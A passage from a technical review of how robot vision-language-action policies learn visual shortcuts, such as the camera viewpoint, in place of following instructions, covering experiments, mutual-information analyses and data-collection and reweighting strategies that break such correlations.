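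| Design | Task–viewpoint combinations | Normalised mutual information | Uncertainty about the task once the viewpoint is known | Correct guesses from viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two viewpoints, one for each group | 10 | 0.46 | 2.3 bits | 20% |
| Ten viewpoints, one for each task | 10 | 1.00 | 0 bits | 100% |
| Ten viewpoints, five for each group, with every task in a group filmed from all five | 50 | 0.30 | 2.3 bits | 20% |
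| Ten viewpoints, with every task filmed from all ten | 100 | 0 | 3.3 bits | 10% |

The first value is $2 \times 1/(3.32+1)$, because the viewpoint gives one bit of information about the task, and the entropy is 3.32 bits for the ten tasks and one bit for the two viewpoints. If each task has its own viewpoint, the viewpoint gives all 3.32 bits and the value is 1.

The last three designs have the same ten camera angles, and all four could have the same number of demonstrations. The last three would score the same on a count of viewpoints, even though the viewpoint identifies the task in one of them and gives no information about it in another.

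The shortcut may not be the only reason MiniVLA failed. The original data showed the bowl in five places from the same viewpoint, so the policy could learn how changes in the image correspond to changes in where the arm should go. With one viewpoint per task, the data showed the bowl in only one place from each viewpoint. Even a policy that followed the instruction might have missed the bowl in a crossed trial, which would be a competence failure.

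### Changing the model and keeping the data

Gerigk and colleagues trained their VLAs on two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, each with its own viewpoint. Besides π0, π0.5, MiniVLA and SmolVLA, they built several variants of SmolVLA:

- SmolVLA-VLM has the same backbone as SmolVLA, called SmolVLM2, but its action expert starts from random weights instead of pretrained ones.
- SmolVLA-V1 uses the older SmolVLM1 as its backbone.
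- SmolVLA-PG uses PaliGemma, the backbone of π0.
- SmolVLA-Qwen uses Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best average benchmark results of the backbones they compared.

They also trained most of these models in RoboTwin, where the robot had to place a cube on the left or right mat. The background was brown in every demonstration of the left placement and white in every demonstration of the right. The table shows averages over three training runs, and the LIBERO figures are for the largest difference in viewpoint.

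| Model | LIBERO, in-distribution success | LIBERO, OOD success | LIBERO, shortcut rate | RoboTwin, OOD success | RoboTwin, shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 34% | 4% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

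The dataset alone therefore can't determine how often a policy takes the shortcut. But none of these models exceeded 10% OOD success, so in these two tests the choice of model changed how the policy failed much more than whether it failed. In most crossed trials, SmolVLA succeeded at neither task, although it didn't pursue the wrong one.

#### Swapping the backbone

Replacing SmolVLA's backbone generally worsened its results. The version with PaliGemma was the most prone to shortcuts, which fits the high shortcut rates of π0. The version with Qwen2.5-VL had low success and a high shortcut rate, even though Qwen2.5-VL does well on benchmarks. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that neither a backbone's size nor its general performance predicts how robust the policy will be.

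However, these swaps may have changed more than the backbone. SmolVLA's action expert had been pretrained with SmolVLM2, and Gerigk and colleagues don't state whether the other versions kept the expert's pretrained weights. If those versions started with a random action expert, the fair comparison is with SmolVLA-VLM, which also started with one. On LIBERO, the shortcut rate was 45% for SmolVLA-V1 and 17% for SmolVLA-VLM, with standard deviations of 26 and 28 percentage points over three runs each. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. In RoboTwin, both had a rate of 100%.

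The evidence that the backbone matters is therefore stronger for PaliGemma than for the two SmolVLM versions. Comparing SmolVLA directly with π0 doesn't isolate the backbone's effect either, because the two models also differ in size and pretraining, and SmolVLA normally keeps its backbone and image encoder frozen during training.

#### Pretraining the action expert

SmolVLA and SmolVLA-VLM share a backbone but differ in whether the action expert was pretrained. In all three runs in RoboTwin, SmolVLA never took the shortcut and SmolVLA-VLM always did. Both succeeded in at least 95% of in-distribution trials, so the difference isn't due to SmolVLA-VLM failing to learn the tasks.

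The LIBERO results are less consistent. Gerigk and colleagues write that neither model showed shortcut behaviour there, but in their table SmolVLA-VLM has an average shortcut rate of 17% at the largest viewpoint difference. Action pretraining improved success, and SmolVLA completed some crossed trials at each of the three viewpoint differences they tested.

Pretraining alone doesn't prevent the shortcut, since π0 and π0.5 also had pretrained action experts and almost always took it. Gerigk and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied tasks teaches a model to use language. If so, its benefit would depend on how much the pretraining data required the model to use language, and many pooled robot datasets require little of this.

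A comparison by Xu and colleagues suggests another possible reason. They pretrained an action expert on images and actions, without instructions, then trained the whole model with language. On simulated pick-and-place tasks, this raised success with unseen objects from 56% to 84%, and with unseen containers from 66% to 92%. An expert that receives no instructions can't learn to follow them, so part of the benefit may come from learning how to move before learning which task to choose. They measured success rather than which task the robot attempted, so their result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer shortcuts.

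#### The model's advantage depends on the cue

In Gerigk and colleagues' real-robot tests, SmolVLA took no shortcuts when only the cup's colour indicated the task, but took them in 11 of 40 crossed trials when the blue towel also indicated it. SmolVLA-V1 took the shortcut in 7 of 40 trials with colour alone and in all 40 with both cues.

Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact rates could change. But the second cue made both models worse, and SmolVLA-V1's success rate in crossed trials fell from 57.5% to zero.

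### Where the cue enters the model

Gerigk and colleagues also looked inside the models to see how the viewpoint came to determine the action. They examined the action tokens, the internal positions where the model computes the robot's movement. The model updates a list of numbers for each token layer by layer, and the researchers averaged the lists in the final layer into a single vector, $h(x)$.

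#### Action margin

They first calculated the average of $h$ for each of the two pairings seen in training. In a crossed case, where the instruction is for task A but the image has the cue for task B, $c_{\text{task}}$ is the average for the training pairing with the same instruction, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ is the average for the one with the same cue. The action margin is

$$m(x) = \frac{\lVert h(x)-c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h(x)-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}.$$

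The margin runs from −1, when the vector equals the average for ordinary training cases with the same instruction, to 1, when it equals the average for training cases with the same cue. For example, if the two averages are 10 units apart, and the crossed case lies 8 units from the task average and 4 from the cue average, the margin is $(8-4)/10 = 0.4$, which means the model's internal state is closer to the one in which it performs the wrong task.

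Gerigk and colleagues used only the first image of each episode, so every case was at the same stage of the movement and nobody had to run the robot. They also fixed the random noise from which the model generates its action.

They computed the margin for seven models at three viewpoint differences, 21 cases in all, and compared it with the shortcut rate. The rank correlation, Kendall's $\tau_b$, was 0.83, which means that, leaving ties aside, the case with the higher margin also had the higher shortcut rate in about eleven of every twelve pairs.

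The reported p-value for this correlation is very small, but its calculation treats the cases as independent, although each model appears three times. The margin could still help a team choose among backbones with little effort. The team would first have to fine-tune each candidate on its data and decide which cue to cross, so it couldn't use the margin to find a cue that nobody suspects. The margin also measures which task the model is heading towards, not whether it completes the task, so it wouldn't have shown that SmolVLA fails most crossed trials.

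#### Attention knockout

In these models, attention is the operation by which action tokens take in information from the images, the instruction, the robot's state and one another. An attention knockout blocks one of these sources at one layer. Gerigk and colleagues measured how the margin changed:

$$\Delta m = m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{knockout}}.$$

If the margin is 0.3 normally and 0.1 with the images blocked, $\Delta m$ is 0.2, so the images were pushing the model towards the shortcut. A negative $\Delta m$ means the blocked source was pushing the model towards the instructed task.

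In π0, SmolVLA-V1 and SmolVLA, visual information moved the action tokens towards the cue in the early layers. In later layers, information from the instruction and exchanges among the action tokens could move the tokens back. This correction was strongest in SmolVLA. In the models that took the shortcut more often, it was weak, or the same sources moved the tokens further towards the cue.

This would explain why SmolVLA avoids the wrong task even though the viewpoint affects it. It also means a model can be robust even if the background affects it, as long as the instruction has more influence by the final layer.

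Visual and language information aren't completely separate, though. According to Zhang and colleagues, the image tokens in π0.5 attend to the instruction before the action tokens attend to the image tokens. Blocking the image tokens in a model of this kind therefore also blocks whatever information they have taken from the instruction. Each knockout affects only one layer, so the same information may still reach the action tokens through another.

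#### Language share

The third measure compares how strongly the instruction and the cue influence the action tokens. Gerigk and colleagues draw a line between the two training averages and measure two movements along it. Language steering, $S_L$, is how far $h$ moves on average when they swap the instruction and keep the image. Cue steering, $S_V$, is how far it moves when they swap the images and keep the instruction. Then

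$$\text{language share} = \frac{|S_L|}{|S_L|+|S_V|}.$$

If both tasks have the same number of images, the definitions imply that $S_L$ and $S_V$ add up to the distance between the two averages. When $S_L$ and $S_V$ are both positive, the language share is the fraction of that distance due to the instruction. If the averages are 10 units apart and changing the instruction moves $h$ by 3 of those units, the share is 0.3.

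SmolVLA began training with a comparatively high language share. Action pretraining raised the starting share in both SmolVLA and π0, which supports the idea that pretraining helps a model use language. During ordinary training on the two tasks, the share rose too little or fell. This is expected when the viewpoint predicts the task perfectly, because relying more on the instruction then does not lower the training loss.

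A high language share doesn't guarantee that the policy will follow the instruction. In one experiment, Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention to the images during training, which raised the share above 90% in every model they tested. π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed trials and π0.5 in 79%.

The measure also counts any difference between the two sets of images as part of the cue. If the objects are in different places in the two tasks, their arrangement contributes to $S_V$ along with the viewpoint, even though the robot needs to know where the objects are.

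#### When the instruction is the source of the error

The language instruction can itself lead the arm to the wrong place. In Zhang and colleagues' study of VLAs that return to an object's old location, π0.5 could use the instruction in two ways. Its image tokens could attend to the object's name and pass on the object's location, or its action tokens could attend to the instruction directly.

When the named object was moved, π0.5 reached it in 29 of 200 simulated trials with both routes open. Blocking the route through the image tokens reduced this to 0. Blocking the direct route raised it to 64 and nearly halved the number of times the gripper closed at the object's old location. With the direct route blocked and the object in its original place, π0.5 still reached it in 199 of 200 trials.

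So the instruction helped π0.5 find the object by one route and drew the arm to a memorised place by the other. Language share counts both effects together. In Gerigk and colleagues' two-task LIBERO test, a policy that memorised a place for each instruction would also appear to behave correctly, because each instruction always refers to the same place.

### What the two sets of results imply together

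Zhang and colleagues found that π0 used instructions better than SmolVLA when they kept a LIBERO scene unchanged and gave the policy the training instruction for another object in it, so SmolVLA is not always the better of the two. The table shows where the gripper first closed.

| Model | Trials | Location of the scene's original task | Training location of the newly named object |
|---|---|---|---|
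| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 |

Gerigk and colleagues found a shortcut rate of 0% for SmolVLA and 99% for π0. SmolVLA usually ignored the new instruction, whereas π0 responded to it in nearly every trial, but by going to a memorised location.

The two studies differ in the cue and the training data. Gerigk and colleagues used the viewpoint as the cue and fine-tuned the models on only two tasks, so the instruction was never needed during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used the arrangement of objects as the cue and tested models fine-tuned on a broader set of LIBERO tasks. Some of those tasks share a scene, which may have trained π0 to keep using the instruction. Either difference could have reversed the models' ranking, so a low shortcut rate is better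 understood as a result for one model, cue and dataset than as a general property of the model.

The data determine whether a policy can do well in training without the instruction. *LangForce* found only a small performance gap on the RoboCasa benchmark between VLAs trained with instructions and VLAs trained without them, which suggests that the benchmark's training data made this possible. How often a VLA learns to ignore the instruction depends on its backbone, its pretraining and how easily it can detect a cue to use instead.

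Changing the data is more dependable than changing the model, because a cue that is independent of the task can't help any model predict the action. A more robust model is only less likely to follow a cue that remains in the data, and SmolVLA did so in over a quarter of trials once the background changed with the task. A better model can still be worthwhile when nobody can collect new data. On the real robot with both cues present, SmolVLA succeeded in 47.5% of crossed trials and SmolVLA-V1 in none.

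None of these experiments trained a policy on a pool as large as OXE while varying how it was put together. Xing and colleagues used at most ten simulated tasks, and Gerigk and colleagues used two at a time. Two paired tasks are a particularly severe case, because the cue alone identifies the task. In a pool where each scene has several tasks, the policy needs the instruction to choose among them, and might take the shortcut less often. A test with one task per cue also can't detect a partial shortcut, in which the policy uses the scene to narrow down the tasks and the instruction to choose among the rest.

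## Collecting new data that breaks the correlation

People planning new recordings decide which factors to vary, which to hold fixed, which tasks to share with other laboratories and in what order to record. Most studies of these decisions measure how often a policy succeeds on a new task or in a new setting, and very few record which task the robot attempted. Advice on preventing shortcuts therefore has to rest partly on success rates and partly on the mixture model.

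### Which factors to vary

Saxena, Bronars and colleagues (2025) studied this question in simulation in *What Matters in Learning from Large-Scale Datasets for Robot Manipulation*. They used about 500 human demonstrations to generate about a million more, in eight scenes that stand for different laboratories. In their main experiments, a user trains a policy on a small set of demonstrations of one target task together with a large pool. The pool matches the user's demonstrations in every factor but one.

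The table gives success rates for a task in which the arm opens a drawer and puts a bowl inside. Each row names the factor that differs between the user's demonstrations and the pool. The last four columns show the effect of varying one factor more widely in the pool.

| Factor that differs | No pool | Pool with little variation | Varied cameras | Varied object textures | Varied table textures | Varied object layouts |
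|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 17% | 43% | 90% | 43% | 43% | 30% |
| Object texture | 30% | 93% | 97% | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Table texture | 43% | 67% | 80% | 63% | 83% | 70% |
| Object layout | 10% | 27% | 47% | 33% | 27% | 57% |

Varying the cameras helped in every row, and more than doubled success when the user's camera was in a new position. When the layout differed, varying the layouts helped most, probably because new layouts require new arm movements, which visual variety can't provide. Object texture hardly mattered, since a pool with the wrong textures and little variation still raised success from 30% to 93%. The rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 trials each, so a difference of 10 points may be due to chance.

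Saxena and colleagues repeated part of the study on a real arm, with 20 trials per policy. Matching the pool's cameras to the user's raised success by 25–50%, and a pool with mismatched textures still raised it by 40–65%. In a task with a can and a bin, success rose from 30% to 60% with a wider range of layouts. The user's own demonstrations also became more varied, however, so the pool may not explain the whole gain.

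These experiments don't test for shortcuts, because each policy had only one target task and a low score could mean that it couldn't control the arm from the new angle. A texture that makes little difference to control could still reveal the task, for instance if each laboratory used cups of a different colour. When Gerigk and colleagues made cup colour the only cue, one of their two models took the shortcut in 7 of 40 trials. Texture may therefore need attention in a pooled dataset even if it can be a low priority in a single-task one.

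Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, compared three ways of choosing a tenth of AgiBot World, a dataset of over a million demonstrations from one type of robot. One sample came from a random tenth of the scenes, and another from the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the later tests. The third took a tenth of the demonstrations of every task, which kept the full range of scenes and skills. They pretrained a policy on each sample, fine-tuned it on four tasks, such as pouring water and folding shorts, and scored its attempts, with partial credit for incomplete ones.

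| Pretraining data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| A tenth, from few scenes | 0.33 |
| A tenth, from few tasks | 0.36 |
| A tenth, from all scenes and tasks | 0.46 |

Pretraining on few scenes gained 0.05 over no pretraining, while pretraining on the same amount of varied data gained 0.18. Shi and colleagues also conclude that variety in scenes matters more than variety in skills, because pretraining on few scenes gave the worst results when they added visual distractions or changed the objects and surroundings.

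The evidence for that ranking is weaker. The tasks in the second sample were hand-picked to suit the tests, which gave it an advantage unrelated to scenes. Restricting the scenes probably also restricted the tasks, since tasks tend to differ from place to place. The clearest result is that narrowing the data in either way removed most of the benefit of pretraining.

A team could also measure the effect of each factor on its own robot. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) presents a method that predicts how performance would change with more data for each factor and uses the predictions to divide a fixed budget among the factors. The real-robot experiments used about 15 out-of-distribution trials per policy, too few to make small differences between the curves meaningful.

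### Which factors to hold fixed

No dataset can vary every factor. Xing and colleagues advise data collectors to hold constant the factors that are unimportant or hard to vary, and to vary the others systematically.

Fixing a factor prevents a shortcut only if every laboratory fixes it at the same value. If each laboratory bolts its camera at a different angle, the angle still identifies the laboratory. A policy trained with one common angle may fail when somebody moves the camera, so this choice suits robots that will always have the same camera mount.

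Operator speed is a good candidate for standardisation. Many policies predict a fixed number of future movements at a time, so if two operators follow the same path at different speeds, the same image is paired with a short stretch of the path in one demonstration and a long stretch in the other. Shi and colleagues trained a model to estimate the typical speed for each image and rescaled the demonstrations to match. This raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, about the same gain as using 2.5 times as much pretraining data.

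They kept differences in the path itself, because these can reflect useful alternative strategies. They corrected the speeds after collection, so it is still untested whether asking operators to keep a similar pace would work as well. Speed differences do not make a policy choose the wrong task, but they add noise that more demonstrations from more operators may not remove.

### The argument from π0.5 and Gemini Robotics

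Xing and colleagues see support for their advice in two leading policies, π0.5 and Gemini Robotics. They say that π0.5's developers kept the tasks fixed, while Gemini Robotics' developers kept the environments and robots fixed, and that both varied other factors. Both approaches could work because a policy can't infer the task from the home if the same tasks recur in every home, or from the background if all tasks share one environment.

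But this explanation is an after-the-fact interpretation of successful models, not an experimental result. It depends on how often each task occurs in each environment, which Xing and colleagues don't report for either dataset. They also don't compare two versions of a model that differ only in how tightly the developers controlled the data, so more data, a better backbone or a better training method could also explain the success.

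Later tests show that pretraining on controlled data doesn't protect a policy from a badly designed fine-tuning set. Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on two tasks with different viewpoints, and the policy took the shortcut in every crossed trial at the largest viewpoint difference. Xing and colleagues also count π0 among the policies trained on controlled data, but the π0 they fine-tuned often acted on the camera viewpoint instead of the instruction. Some developers still use mixed pools, for example to train RLDX-1.

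The closest thing to an experiment is a comparison by Shi and colleagues of two versions of RDT, a policy designed for use on several robots. One was pretrained on OXE and the other on AgiBot World, whose collectors used one type of robot and a standard camera arrangement. The researchers then fine-tuned both on other robots.

In ManiSkill, a simulator with a Franka arm, the OXE version was slightly ahead with 125 demonstrations per task. The two were level at 250, and the AgiBot version led with more, even though OXE includes Franka arms and AgiBot World does not. On a real two-armed robot, with 100 demonstrations per task, the AgiBot version averaged 0.43 and the OXE version 0.38. The AgiBot version was ahead on four of the five tasks.

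This is evidence that a pool doesn't need data from many robots to be useful on a new robot. It doesn't show that keeping the robot the same was the reason, because AgiBot World also had trained operators and stricter quality checks. The tests also didn't record whether either version attempted the wrong task.

### Which tasks to share between laboratories

The most direct evidence on whether collecting new data can prevent shortcuts comes from a small real-robot experiment. Xing and colleagues started with a set-up like their tissue bag and snack bag test, in which each camera filmed only one task. They then added demonstrations of a third task, putting paper in a basket, filmed from both cameras, and fine-tuned π0 again. They call the added demonstrations a bridge because the two sub-datasets now share a task.

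| Training data | Shortcut degree | OOD success |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third task from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |

The bridge worked better than a cheaper alternative, in which they used software to generate each task's images from the other camera's viewpoint.

Xing and colleagues report 10 trials per crossed condition for the test with the two bags. If the same number applies here, each row covers 20 crossed trials, and success rose from 4 trials to 15. If the bridge had made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 0.1% of the time. A shortcut degree of 0 means that the evaluators saw no sign of the shortcut in any trial, so the five remaining failures were attempts at the correct task. But 20 trials without a shortcut are compatible with a true shortcut rate of up to 17%.

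#### What the bridge changed in the data

Let $b$ be the share of each sub-dataset that consists of the shared task. The viewpoint still provides one bit of information in the original tasks, because it tells them apart, but none about the shared task. The mutual information is therefore $1-b$ bits. The entropy of the viewpoint is 1 bit, and the entropy of the task is $h(b) + 1 - b$, where $h(b) = -b\log_2 b-(1-b)\log_2(1-b)$. This gives

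$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2(1-b)}{2-b+h(b)}.$$

Xing and colleagues don't report how many bridge demonstrations they added. The table, calculated for this report, shows how adding different numbers of them affects a dataset with 20 demonstrations of each original task.

| Bridge demonstrations | Share of the data | Normalised mutual information | Uncertainty about the task once the viewpoint is known |
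|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| 10 | 20% | 0.63 | 0.72 bits |
| 20 | 33% | 0.52 | 0.92 bits |
| 40 | 50% | 0.40 | 1.00 bit |
| 80 | 67% | 0.30 | 0.92 bits |

With 20 bridge demonstrations from each camera, half of each sub-dataset would be shared, and the normalised value would fall from 1 to 0.4. The last column may be more important. Without the bridge, π0 could infer the right task in every demonstration from the viewpoint alone, without using the instruction. The bridge demonstrations would prevent this because each camera would show two tasks.

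This holds only if the image doesn't identify the task in some other way. If the paper and basket were on the table only during the third task, π0 could recognise that task from the objects. A laboratory that records bridge data should therefore keep the objects for every task in view throughout.

Even with the bridge, the original correlation remained, because the training data contained no example of either original task from the other camera. A policy could have made no mistakes in training by using the instruction to recognise the shared task and the viewpoint to choose between the other two. π0 evidently didn't learn this mixed rule. Xing and colleagues believe that seeing one task from both cameras taught it to disregard the viewpoint. It may also be simpler for a policy to use the instruction for all demonstrations once it has to use it for some.

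#### What the experiment leaves open

Xing and colleagues added the bridge demonstrations to the original ones and report no comparison with the total number of demonstrations held constant. The larger number alone is unlikely to explain the drop in shortcut degree, but it could have contributed to the higher success rate, because π0 trained on more examples of moving objects with this arm.

Two controls would help identify the cause of any benefit from the bridge. In the first, each camera films an additional task of its own. Each camera then has two tasks, as with the bridge, so if this control worked equally well, the benefit would come from the policy having to read the instruction rather than from sharing a task. In the second, the collectors use the additional demonstrations to film the original tasks from the opposite cameras. This directly contradicts the shortcut and should work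 at least as well as the bridge, but it would not show whether a shared task helps with tasks that remain unshared.

If 27 laboratories each have one task, filming every task in every laboratory would mean covering 729 combinations. Having them all film one additional shared task would add only 27 to the 27 they already have. But task and laboratory would still be correlated. Their normalised mutual information would be 0.90 if the shared task made up 10% of each laboratory's data, and 0.58 if it made up 50%. Xing and colleagues tested only two sub-datasets, so nobody knows whether one shared task would be enough to connect 27 laboratories' data.

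### Pairing demonstrations across robots

Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, tested a similar idea with different robots. They fine-tuned π0.5 on a small set of demonstrations from a target robot, together with data from other robots, and used 50 demonstrations for each robot and task. In simulation, they compared three ways of relating the robots' data to one another:

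- Unpaired demonstrations have only the task labels in common.
- Task-paired demonstrations show different robots doing the same task with the same objects and starting conditions.
- Trajectory-paired demonstrations also follow similar paths.

Researchers separately varied the camera, the scene's appearance, and the robot's arm and gripper. For cameras and appearance, greater variety raised the success rate by an average of 17 percentage points, and pairing the trajectories added about 6 more. For arms and grippers, greater variety raised it only from 42% to 44%, but paired data outperformed unpaired data by an average of 23 points.

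The study also concludes that choosing arms and grippers to resemble the target robot works better than choosing a broad range. Its figures don't support this, since success was 62% with the targeted choice and 64% with the broad one. The benefit of pairing is much larger and also appeared on real robots, where replacing part of an OXE mixture with paired demonstrations improved success by 22.5% on average according to the abstract, or 25% according to the results section.

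One of Yang and colleagues' tests resembles the bridge experiment. Policies whose only data for two tasks came from Bridge never succeeded at those tasks on a different robot. After the researchers added paired demonstrations, success reached 75% for putting a strawberry in a pot and 65% for stacking blocks. The paired demonstrations therefore helped the policy use Bridge demonstrations that had no counterpart on the new robot.

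Pairing may have helped for a different reason than in the bridge experiment, though. Even the unpaired data shared task labels across robots, and pairing not only separated the task from the robot but also showed how one arm's movements correspond to another's. Yang and colleagues measured only success, and a robot that had learned this correspondence would succeed more often even if it had never confused the tasks. Their results are a good reason to record the same task in the same scene on each robot, but they are weaker evidence about shortcuts.

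### Covering combinations cheaply

Crossing every factor with every other soon becomes impractical. With five factors and ten values each, there are 100,000 combinations. In an influential earlier study, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, asked whether a policy could learn the values separately and cope with combinations it had never seen. They compared several patterns:

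- The L pattern starts from one base combination and changes a single factor at a time, returning to the base in between.
- The staircase pattern also changes one factor at a time, but keeps each change and continues from there.
- The diagonal pattern changes all the factors at once, so that no value occurs twice.

In simulation with two factors of ten values each, policies trained on data from these patterns in many cases performed nearly as well as policies trained on the full grid, with 20 changes to the scene instead of 100. With five factors, only the staircase pattern did much better than picking combinations at random.

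They then had a real arm put a fork in a container and varied the fork, its position, the container, and the table's height and texture. They collected 160 demonstrations in the L pattern and tested the resulting policy on 90 unseen combinations of two changes.

| Training data | Successes on unseen combinations |
|---|---|
| L pattern, plus BridgeData V2 | 59 of 90 |
| L pattern only | 28 of 90 |
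| No variation, plus BridgeData V2 | 22 of 90 |

The policy needed both the new variation and BridgeData V2, a large existing dataset for the same type of arm. In two new kitchens, a policy trained on staircase data plus BridgeData V2 succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 24 for the L pattern and 1 for data without variation.

The policy handled some pairs of factors much better than others. It succeeded in 8 of 9 combinations of a new fork and a new table texture, but only 2 of 9 combinations of a new fork position and a new table height. Both position and height change how the arm has to move, so Gao and colleagues suggest collecting data on more combinations of such factors.

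#### A risk when the task is one of the factors

Gao and colleagues kept the task the same within each experiment and gave the policy a goal state instead of a written instruction, so their patterns could not create a shortcut between task and scene. The same patterns can create one if the task is also treated as a factor to vary. The table, calculated for this reference, applies the patterns to four tasks and four scenes, with the same number of demonstrations for each combination.

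| Pattern | Combinations | Normalised mutual information | Uncertainty about the task once the scene is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 4 | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| Staircase | 7 | 0.56 | 0.86 bits |
| L | 7 | 0.31 | 1.14 bits |
| Full grid | 16 | 0 | 2.00 bits |

The diagonal gives each task its own scene, which is the worst possible design for preventing shortcuts. The L pattern has lower mutual information between scene and task than the staircase, but three of its four scenes show only the base task. In the staircase, three of the four scenes show two tasks, so the policy needs the instruction in three scenes instead of one. Nobody appears to have tested whether the L pattern or the staircase leads to fewer shortcuts.

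It is safer to use a sparse pattern only to choose the scenes, and then record every task in each scene. With four tasks, three backgrounds, three viewpoints and three table heights, the full grid has 108 combinations. A staircase through the backgrounds, viewpoints and heights gives seven scenes, and recording all four tasks in each takes 28 combinations. The background and viewpoint would still be correlated with each other, but not with the task.

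### Keeping factors independent within a session

A careful plan can still fail if the surroundings change during recording, as they did in the Berkeley AutoLab UR5 data. Recording each task in one long block makes such changes likely to coincide with a switch of task, because daylight, clutter and the operator can all change between blocks.

Rotating the tasks removes much of this risk. In the schedule below, each of four tasks occupies each time slot once.

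| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Day 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Day 3 | C | D | A | B |
| Day 4 | D | A | B | C |

The day and the time of day don't reveal the task, but an event that lasts for only one slot still can. If somebody leaves a red coat on a chair during the second slot of day 1, the coat appears only with task B. Shorter slots reduce this problem because the coat would probably stay there through several tasks. Switching tasks after every ten demonstrations takes more effort than switching every two hours, but the extra effort is small when all the objects are already on the table and only the instruction changes.

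If one person records all the demonstrations of task A, that person's sleeve, pace and way of arranging the objects are correlated with task A. Each operator should therefore record every task, in about the same proportions as the other operators.

Collectors should also record the camera position, background, operator, time and object positions for each demonstration. When Saxena and colleagues wanted to select useful parts of DROID, they had to label the objects and their colours themselves and infer object positions from the gripper's movements. With these records, a team can count at the end of each day how often each task occurs with each camera position, background, operator and so on, and correct any imbalance while the set-up is still in place.

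### A worked plan for three laboratories

Suppose three laboratories can together collect 540 demonstrations to train a policy to pick up any of six objects, with each object counted as one task. Each laboratory has its own background, and there are three possible camera positions. A scene is a combination of background and camera position. The table compares five plans, using figures calculated for this report.

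| Plan | Combinations | Demonstrations of each | Normalised mutual information between object and scene | Uncertainty about the object once the scene is known | Objects to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: two objects per laboratory, one camera position each | 6 | 90 | 0.76 | 1.0 bit | 6 |
| One factor at a time | 10 | 54 | 0.31 | 1.6 bits | 8 |
| Bridge: three shared objects and one of its own per laboratory | 12 | 45 | 0.20 | 2.0 bits | 12 |
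| Bridge, with all three camera positions in every laboratory | 36 | 15 | 0.14 | 2.0 bits | 12 |
| Full grid | 54 | 10 | 0 | 2.6 bits | 18 |

The plan that varies one factor at a time has weaknesses that the table doesn't show. It uses one laboratory, one camera position and one object as a base. All six objects appear in the base scene, but the other four scenes show only the base object. In those scenes, which supply 40% of the demonstrations, a policy can ignore the instruction and always pick up the base object. The base laboratory would also have to collect 432 demonstrations, while each of the others would collect only 54.

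In the bridge plans, every scene contains four objects in equal proportions, so the policy needs the instruction in every scene. Each laboratory's own object still appears against only one background. The policy will hopefully learn from the shared objects to ignore the background, as π0 seems to have done with the viewpoint. This is the least certain part of the plan, because the evidence for it is a single experiment with two cameras.

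Using all the camera positions in every laboratory makes the viewpoint independent of the object. A laboratory can do this without reducing the number of demonstrations from each position if it mounts three cameras and films every demonstration with all of them. This would give 45 recordings of each combination instead of 15. The three recordings of a demonstration show the same movement, so they add visual variety but no new examples of how to move the arm.

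The full grid is the safest choice if the laboratories can obtain all six objects and ten demonstrations are enough to learn each combination. Gao and colleagues also used ten per combination, but for one task with a goal state. The object's starting position should vary within each set of ten, since position was one of the hardest factors for their policy to combine with others.

Whichever plan they choose, the laboratories should reserve some combinations for testing. The bridge plans already leave some out, so a laboratory can borrow an object that only another laboratory recorded and see whether the robot picks it up or goes for a familiar one. With the full grid, they could omit a different scene for each object, which would leave six crossed combinations for the test. Dividing the demonstrations equally among the remaining 48 combinations would raise the normalised mutual information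 only from 0 to 0.06.

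## Reweighting and augmenting data already collected

When a team cannot record new demonstrations, it can change how often each existing one appears in training, or edit their images to create new combinations of task and scene. Changing the frequencies takes less work, but it can only use combinations already in the pool.

### Learning how often to sample each dataset

The RT-X models, released with OXE, were trained on about a dozen of the pool's datasets, weighted by expert judgement. *Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024) replaced this judgement with an optimisation that searched for weights that would help a policy even on the dataset where it does worst.

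Simply giving more weight to datasets with a high training loss would favour noisy recordings that no policy can predict. Re-Mix therefore compares the policy $\pi_\theta$ with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\min_\theta \max_\alpha \sum_i \alpha_i\big[L_i(\pi_\theta) - L_i(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the weight of dataset $i$ and $L_i$ is the loss on it. The difference in brackets is the excess loss. If both models have a loss of 0.8 on a noisy dataset, the excess is zero and the dataset gains no weight. If the policy has a loss of 0.5 on another dataset and the reference has 0.4, there is room to improve, so the weight goes there. The method has four steps:

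1. Rescale the actions of each dataset separately and sort them into bins, so that losses are comparable between datasets.
2. Train the reference model on all the datasets in proportion to their size, and stop before it overfits to any of them.
3. Train a second policy while shifting weight towards the datasets where it lags furthest behind the reference.
4. Average the weights over this second run and use them to train the final policy.

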